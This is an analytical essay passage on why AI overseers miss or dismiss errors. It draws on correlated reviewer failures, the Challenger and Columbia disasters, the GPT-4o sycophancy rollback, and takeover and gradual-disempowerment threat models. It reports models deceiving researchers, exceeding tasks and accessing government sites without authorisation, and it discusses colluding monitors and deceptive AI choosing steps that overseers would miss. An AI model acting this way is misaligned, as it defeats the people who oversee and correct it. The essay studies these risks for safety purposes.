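The experts' preferences don't show which proposals would have worked, and the experts agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussing them. A reader of an online summary of *TASTE* also objected that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 couldn't search the web. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what AI reviewers could do with more time. It does show that overseers can't yet rely on a model's quick preference between proposals, and the experts' disagreements make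 it hard to train a better judge.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

An overseer who doubts one reviewer can add a second. Suppose each misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 4 percent of errors (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20 percent will still get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Most pairs fall in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

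share missed by both = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If *p* and *q* are 20 percent, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the share that both miss from 4 to 8 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 triples it to 12 percent.

Programs written by separate teams can share errors, though engineers once hoped they wouldn't. Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities independently write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, then ran every version on a million test cases. Every program was right at least 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including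 two cases on which eight failed. That was about ten times as many shared failures as independent errors would have produced. Some cases were harder than others, and students who hadn't copied one another got the same ones wrong.

AI reviewers can share errors in the same way. Shen and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 13. They shared 21, so adding Haiku as a second reviewer would have caught only five of the patches Opus missed. Some of the shared misses may be patches with disputed labels.

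Haiku and Opus come from the same company, but pairing models from different companies may not help much more. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false statements. They trained simple programs to read each model's internal activity and tell whether the model treated a statement as true. With one type of program, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of program, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Differences between models help little if the more different model also makes more mistakes. The paper also cites a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

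Contradictions can reveal some errors that models share, even without an answer key. Suppose an overseer asks two models, in separate questions, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, and the overseer can tell without doing the arithmetic. But if both say yes only to the second question, their answers are consistent and wrong. The models an overseer would most like to use rarely contradict themselves, so this check may find few of their shared errors.

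### Which errors have become easier to see?

AI review has helped most with errors that people can easily confirm once someone points them out. Memory bugs are the clearest case, because a reviewer can demonstrate one with an input that makes the program fail. Heartbleed and the wrong formula in JPMorgan's spreadsheet were errors of this type, and so are many of the miscalculations that GPT-5 found in published AI papers. An AI reviewer can point out a flaw of this kind that experts overlooked for decades, and a competent person can then check it in an afternoon.

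AI review has helped less when people must first decide what the output was supposed to do, as with the disputed patches. There is not yet good evidence that AI reviewers can identify which safety research overseers should trust. A critic could have warned investors that mortgages in different cities might default together, but no quick test would have shown how strongly the defaults were correlated.

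A review that finds nothing is also much weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Most of the 271 were probably already there when Opus 4.6 reviewed the code. Its reports were all accurate, but Mozilla could not have told from them how many vulnerabilities the model had missed.

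## Why are visible warning signs dismissed?

Overseers can notice an error and still accept the output, much as Claude Opus 5.5 described the defects in some of the patches it approved. Stopping a harm takes two steps, so

share of errors stopped = share noticed × share of noticed errors that overseers act on.

If overseers notice 90 percent of severe errors but act on only half of those, they stop 45 percent. If better critics raised the share noticed to 99 percent, overseers would still stop only 49.5 percent. Acting on 90 percent of the errors they already notice would raise the figure to 81 percent.

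Sometimes people recognise a severe error and go ahead anyway, as some staff at the rating agencies seem to have done while banks were paying for the ratings. The failure is then blatant but still does harm. At other times people see a sign of the error but judge it harmless, so the failure is subtle to them. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger has been explained in both ways.

### Erosion in the O-rings

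The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its two solid-fuel boosters were built from stacked sections, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. In the cold that morning, the O-rings in one joint failed to seal.

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA knew that hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, which the design didn't allow for. Engineers investigated the damage and tried fixes such as adding heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk.

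The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of the Challenger disaster and argued that engineers and managers had really come to believe the shuttle was safe to fly. She disagreed with the usual account, that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She called the process normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed from it so far.

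In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a cycle. A sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, people compared the damage with what they had accepted in the previous round, not with the original standard. In an invented example, suppose engineers accept any damage up to 20 percent worse than the last limit. After ten rounds, the limit is

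1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

times the original, although nobody ever approved a large change.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the pattern of damage also reassured people. A flight with erosion was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had solved the problem. When damage exceeded the accepted limits, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Once erosion became frequent, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the joints were behaving as predicted.

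Every shuttle flight had anomalies, so the erosion was one of many problems NASA had to consider. NASA always stopped flying to fix a problem that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but the erosion was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it. NASA's response to obvious dangers fits the weak claim that most severe errors are blatant.

NASA also had a four-level review before each launch, which was open to all and meant to be adversarial. But senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their information, so each level built on the conclusions of the one below. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way NASA divided the work kept people from seeing how serious the erosion was, even though nobody was hiding it.

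### The night before the launch

The morning of the Challenger launch was about 15°F colder than any previous launch morning, according to SmartBrief, a business news publisher. In the hours before the launch, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned about the boosters' O-rings in a memo less than a year before. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

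People dismissed the warning signs before the Challenger disaster partly because each booster joint had a second O-ring as a backup. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how people trusted this backup so much that a remark that colder weather was "in the direction of badness" replaced a firm limit of 53°F. A manager can overrule a vague worry more easily than a fixed limit.

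SmartBrief writes that Boisjoly presented hard data, while Columbia Magazine writes that the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. The flight records help to explain the disagreement. Looking only at the flights with damaged O-rings, people saw damage in both cool and warm weather, with no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also counted the undamaged flights:

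| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| **63°F or below** | 4 | 4 |
| **66°F or above** | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about one in 300. The engineers already suspected cold, so this would have been strong support for their argument. But it showed only that cold made damage more likely, and the shuttle had survived damage before.

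### Foam on Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and each safe return had made it seem more acceptable. A few days after the disaster, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam about the same size and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

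Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which found the same pattern as before Challenger. The board criticised NASA's "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". Some engineers raised concerns about the foam while Columbia was still in orbit, but managers didn't defer to them.

NASA made many changes after Challenger, such as recording every anomaly so that staff could follow problems over time and giving astronauts a part in launch decisions. But its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they oversaw, and later budget cuts reduced their staff. Vaughan cautions against judging these changes by Columbia alone, since nobody can count the accidents they may have prevented.

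### Lucky escapes

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

Some of those flights were near misses, in which luck helped prevent a disaster. A near miss should worry people more than an ordinary success, because it shows that something went wrong. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether it does. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

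Further experiments, including one in which students could earn money by running a simulated Mars rover, tested what people do next. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data about failures but gave only some an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read the extra paragraph tended to choose the riskier option.

That could be sensible, since surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, an overseer might know that an AI agent fails once in fifty tasks, yet stop worrying after thirty successes.

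How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that was avoided. A company that logs an AI agent's blocked attempt to delete a database as "safeguard worked" may therefore learn less from it than one that logs "agent tried to delete database".

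### Hindsight and false alarms

The opposing explanation is that the signs were never as clear as they look now. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different ending. They gave that ending a higher probability than people who were told no ending, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The real ending therefore can't have been the only one that seemed predictable.

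Accident investigators are prone to hindsight bias because they start from the disaster and work backwards to the signs that pointed to it. Vaughan writes that the O-ring erosion and the foam were not "the signals of danger they seemed in retrospect".

Organisations also get many false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100 independent checks on each new AI model, and each check has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. A perfectly sound model would then have a more than 99 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. If the company held back every model that set off an alarm, it would release almost no models.

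False alarms don't always make people complacent, though. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina, and Fran threatened the area soon afterwards. The researchers found no evidence that the false alarm about Bertha had made people ignore the warning about Fran.

### Dismissed, or clear only afterwards?

Studying only disasters can't settle which explanation is right, because it leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. In this invented example, a company's testers have a bad feeling about some of its updates:

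| | Updates | Testers uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 5 | 4 |
| **Sound** | 95 | 38 |

Before release, an update that makes a tester uneasy has only a 4 in 42 chance, or about 10 percent, of being harmful. But an investigator who later looked only at the five harmful updates would find that testers had warned about four of them, and might conclude that the company ignored obvious signs.

Ignoring the testers could still be a mistake. If a delay prevents the harm, a 10 percent chance of a harmful release justifies the delay whenever the harm would be more than about ten times as bad as the delay. That chance might not justify delaying a chatbot that could be mildly annoying, but it would justify a delay to prevent an error that could kill thousands of people, even though nine out of ten such delays would prove unnecessary.

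A fairer test would be to give experts the records that existed before each decision, from a mix of cases that turned out well and badly, without telling them the outcomes. If they could pick out the bad cases, the signs were clear enough to use. If they couldn't, hindsight probably explains much of the signs' apparent clarity.

The two explanations also imply different behaviour over time. If people in an organisation are normalizing a sign, they will treat it more leniently as it recurs, without learning anything new about its cause. Hindsight bias alone would not make the standard drift. NASA's standard did drift, which favours Vaughan's account. But the link with cold was hard to see without data from the undamaged flights, so hindsight probably exaggerates how obvious the danger was the night before the launch.

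### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025, is a small example of a company releasing a model after testers noticed a possible problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

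Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. The company's release tests didn't include one for sycophancy. It released the update because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions.

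The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI development, was more sympathetic. It pointed out that models often seem odd during development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check.

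OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody outside the company can fill in the table above for its real releases. But users' approval should have carried little weight against the testers' worry, because people tend to like being flattered and would probably have approved of the update whether it was better or merely more flattering. The automated evaluations didn't measure flattery either, so the testers had the only relevant evidence.

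The mistake was fairly easy to undo. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, noticed a problem by Sunday, and began a rollback on Monday that took about a day. It then promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the metrics looked good.

### A model held back

In September 2026 OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

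OpenAI seems to have learned from its mistake, but the two decisions also differed in other ways. The testers could name the problem in 2026, rather than just sensing that something was wrong as they had in 2025. OpenAI was also under more pressure to be careful. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

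Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it. When caution prevents harm, the result looks the same as a false alarm, which makes the next delay harder to defend. The case shows that a company can act on a visible sign even at some disadvantage to itself. We can infer little from it about weaker signs, which the company may have seen in other models and accepted.

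### Low risk, for what reason?

Anthropic's case is less clear-cut. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", and the report lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

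METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable of catastrophic harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

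NASA's managers failed to distinguish a good outcome from a good reason to expect one. If the models are safe because they lack certain abilities, each safe month is weak evidence about whether the next, more capable model will be safe. A company that took the absence of disasters as proof that its safeguards worked would repeat NASA's reasoning about the O-rings. The review doesn't show that Anthropic has done this, and the company's decision to raise its own rating is some evidence that it hasn't.

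METR's reviewers also faced a version of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, much as NASA's senior reviewers relied on the project's engineers. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions.

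Anthropic supplied extensive internal data along with its report for a second review, which covers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

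## Must an AI catastrophe pass through steps that overseers would notice?

Most of the failures so far came from one design, paper or program that reviewers should have rejected, but an AI catastrophe might need a long series of actions. A system that set out to take control from people would have to gain resources such as money and computers, and eventually stop people from switching it off. Overseers who can't judge the whole plan might still notice one of those actions and intervene.

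### The chain of steps

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence of this kind that ends in human extinction. A hazardous process involving AI has serious real-world effects, these spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover. Each step needs its own explanation. For example, people live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone. Preventing one essential step blocks that route to extinction, though others may remain.

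Suppose a catastrophe needs ten steps, and overseers have a 30 percent chance of noticing each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Overseers who miss most of the steps would therefore still get a warning 97 percent of the time. But the steps may share a blind spot, perhaps because every alarm depends on the same monitoring system. Overseers may also dismiss a warning, as NASA did with the O-rings. Each possibility lowers the chance of stopping the catastrophe:

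| Assumptions | Chance that overseers stop it |
|---|---|
| **Independent chances, and overseers act on any alarm** | 97% |
| **Also a 40% chance of a blind spot covering every step** | 0.6 × 97% ≈ 58% |
| **Also a 50% chance that overseers ignore the alarms** | 0.5 × 58% ≈ 29% |

The last row assumes that overseers who dismiss one alarm dismiss them all. If they judged each alarm separately and acted on half of them, the figure would be 48 percent.

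The chance of an alarm falls from 97 percent to 66 percent if the chain has three steps instead of ten. The argument is therefore considerably weaker if Daniel Ziegler is right that a really intelligent system could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. An alarm is also useful only if it comes before the damage becomes irreversible. If only the first five of the ten steps happen before then, the chance of a useful alarm is 83 percent.

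There may also be more than one attempt. If overseers stop 97 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 25 independent attempts succeeds is about even. But the first failed attempt would probably put people on guard against the rest. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the arithmetic shows only which assumptions matter.

### Could a takeover stay secret?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. Christiano was discussing a company that used powerful AI to impose its will. An AI acting for itself would face the same governments, but it might be better than any company at avoiding their attention.

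Christiano also expects weaker systems to give people some warning. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it can overpower everyone with nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules). Christiano replied that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities. He expects that by the time one system could build such machines, earlier systems would have done something only slightly less impressive.

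But overseers could see AI become more capable and still miss a dangerous action. In the same essay, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup" that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He also thinks there may be no earlier event that convinces everyone of the danger, and that the world could respond badly even if everyone agreed. The COVID pandemic made him less confident that humanity would respond well to a new, very high-stakes challenge.

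The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, is more hopeful about warning signs. In a personal essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose, or break a common-sense rule to get the job done, but its actions still relate to the task, and it doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal.

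If that is right, a model doing a task and another model monitoring it won't secretly work together, and adding more monitors makes a bad step more likely to be noticed. If the models did collude, extra monitors would be useless because they would let every bad step pass. Barak accepts that this kind of scheming could emerge in more capable models. He also warns that AI used only inside a laboratory or for national security has more opportunity to fail silently than a product with millions of users.

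### High stakes and low stakes

Whether one alarm is enough depends partly on how much damage a single decision can do. In a high-stakes setting, one decision, such as launching a nuclear missile, can do irreparable harm. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, because they can collect new data and retrain the AI before anything irreversible happens.

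Christiano gives a formula for how well an AI should do in a low-stakes setting. Compared with an AI that always did what people wanted, its total loss should be no more than roughly

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*.

Here *ρ* is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions made before training catches up, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Suppose an AI answers customers' complaints, a bad answer costs at most $10, and training lags 20 answers behind. Ignoring a constant in the formula, the loss over 10,000 answers is 10 × 20 × 100 = $20,000, or $2 per answer. Over a million answers it is $200,000, or 20 cents per answer. The AI makes mistakes, but people correct them faster than the harm builds up. If one decision could destroy everything, *ρ* would be so large that the formula would offer no reassurance.

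In a high-stakes setting, overseers have to notice something wrong before the irreparable decision, and they can't learn from the first disaster. In a low-stakes setting, they have many more chances to notice and may be able to reverse early harm. If a harm needed 1,000 small steps and people had an independent 1 percent chance of noticing each, they would almost certainly notice at least one.

But the formula assumes that people can tell good results from bad ones. If they can't, retraining won't correct the AI. Christiano warns that even if every big change had to happen slowly, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Overseers might then have almost no chance of noticing each piece, so having a thousand chances to notice a problem might not help.

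### Two stories about losing control

Christiano has written two of the best-known stories about how this could happen. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. For instance, police forces use it to reduce reported crime and end up discouraging complaints and hiding their own failures. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually society becomes too complicated for them to correct.

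Many people in this story object. Populist movements demand reform, and some countries slow their use of AI. But the reforms miss the real problem, and the countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Experts can't agree on whether anything is wrong, partly because people really are getting richer. There may be no moment when everyone recognises that they are losing control.

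In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. At first they gain it by being useful and looking harmless, though sometimes one fails spectacularly and in plain view, such as an automated company that runs off with its money. Christiano worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more. Society comes to depend so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and then a war or natural disaster sets off such a failure. In a quieter version, automated forces ignore an order from military leaders, who notice immediately but may no longer have any way to respond.

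*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a more competent society. AI runs factories, investments and defence, and people can no longer follow its reasoning, so they judge it by results. Early failures are easy to see. An AI adviser puts someone's savings into a fraud, and a factory works with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by penalising AI systems for any deception they later discover, and by adding cameras and audits.

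People have at least two chances to stop the process. The first comes while they still understand it well enough to shut it down. Many are frightened, but a country that stopped alone would become militarily weak. The second comes later, when AI watchdogs warn of dangers. People act on the warnings for a time, but a watchdog can always produce a frightening story, and people gradually lose the ability to tell real dangers from false ones. In the end, the systems for detecting trouble fail without reporting any, and people are dead or powerless.

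A reader asked Christiano why one AI wouldn't earn a reward by exposing what the others were doing. He answered that if an AI could explain the danger in terms people understood, developers would train AIs to do so. For the story to work, the dangerous plans must not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out all the pitfalls. This condition is much stronger than reviewers overlooking a flaw, because the story can't depend on any flaw that people can confirm once an AI has found it, as they often can with a software bug.

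Christiano said this condition made the story more pessimistic than he expects by default. He thought it more likely that AI systems would have time to help solve the problem before events became so hard to understand. He had also made alignment harder in the story than he expected, and set the main changes over about three years. If the changes happened much more slowly, he wrote, the story would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have more time to find solutions.

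### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe might not require any AI to seek power or hide anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to labour, and people influence what companies produce by spending that income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, people would lose much of that influence. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

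Each step toward a catastrophe could be an ordinary decision made in public. A company might replace its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might have AI draft its regulations because that is faster. An overseer could check every set of accounts and every regulation, find them excellent and be right to approve them. The harm would come from the decisions combined, so no single output would need to contain a severe error. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event, and says much of the work of managing it would concern how society absorbs AI.

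Keeping a person involved in the work might not prevent this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects people's values less well, they could win business from people working without AI. Economically important work would then drift away from what people want while people were still doing part of it.

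Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice they were losing control and stop it, even though workers would object to losing their jobs and voters to losing their influence. Companies could use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Any company or country that held back on AI might lose to one that didn't, and rising wealth could disguise the loss of control. Some remedies could also create new dangers. For example, a government that supported people who had lost their jobs would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes.

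Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in such scenarios slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". The scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and trends sometimes reverse. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

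This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, regulation and protest, and explain how AI could weaken each. But they show only that resistance could fail. People who expect to lose their jobs have a strong reason to resist early, while employers and governments still need them. Early resistance is therefore one of the best reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly.

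Resistance could also make things worse. Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many factors with no single event to blame. In one of his examples, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use AI in an attack. The US government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security, China begins a secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first. People notice most of these steps and respond to several, and their responses help to cause the disaster.

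### Deception and accident

Overseers' chances of noticing also depend on whether the AI is trying to avoid detection. In a comment on Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), the AI researcher Leo Gao distinguished three ways an AI's actions could lead to human extinction. The last column of the table below adds what might expose each.

| Route | What the AI knows | What might expose it |
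|---|---|---|
| **Intended harm** | It plans the harm and tries to avoid detection | Signs of deception, or a step it fails to hide |
| **Known side effect** | It expects the harm but doesn't care | An honest answer to the right question |
| **Unforeseen side effect** | It doesn't expect the harm | New research, or early signs of damage |

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, argued that an AI is much less likely to gain enormous power if it isn't thinking about how to deceive people. Overseers will be watching for an AI that is gaining power, so if they miss one, the most likely explanation is that it was trying to avoid notice. Rohin Shah similarly argued that while an AI runs on computers that people can switch off, its easiest plans, such as asking for more resources, would reveal what it was trying to do. To avoid those plans, it would have to consider how people would react.

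Shlegeris granted that a powerful enough AI might not need to think about human resistance, just as people can build a house on an ant colony without planning for the ants' response. He thought this route to disaster substantially less likely. Wentworth thought AI would be that powerful relative to people, and that it wouldn't need abilities far above theirs to be so.

They also disagreed about whether questioning the AI would help. Shlegeris suggested asking it, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its proposal. A capable AI that answered wrongly would probably be lying, while an honest one might tell people to switch it off. Wentworth replied that nobody knew how to train an AI to answer such a question from its own knowledge of the world, so its answer might have little to do with the truth. The question also wouldn't reveal effects that people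 would never notice but would hate if they did. Overseers would have to know what else to ask, which is hard when the AI understands the plan better than they do.

Deception changes the calculation for the ten steps in two ways. A deceptive AI would choose steps that it expected overseers to miss, so their record of catching ordinary mistakes would be weak evidence of their chances of catching the AI. But it would also have to hide its aims throughout training, testing and use, which would give overseers more opportunities to catch it.

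In an accident, the AI doesn't choose its steps to avoid notice, so ordinary checks should work as well as they usually do, provided that someone understands the hazard. At first nobody understood the hazard of CFCs, so companies could make and sell them openly without alarming anyone.
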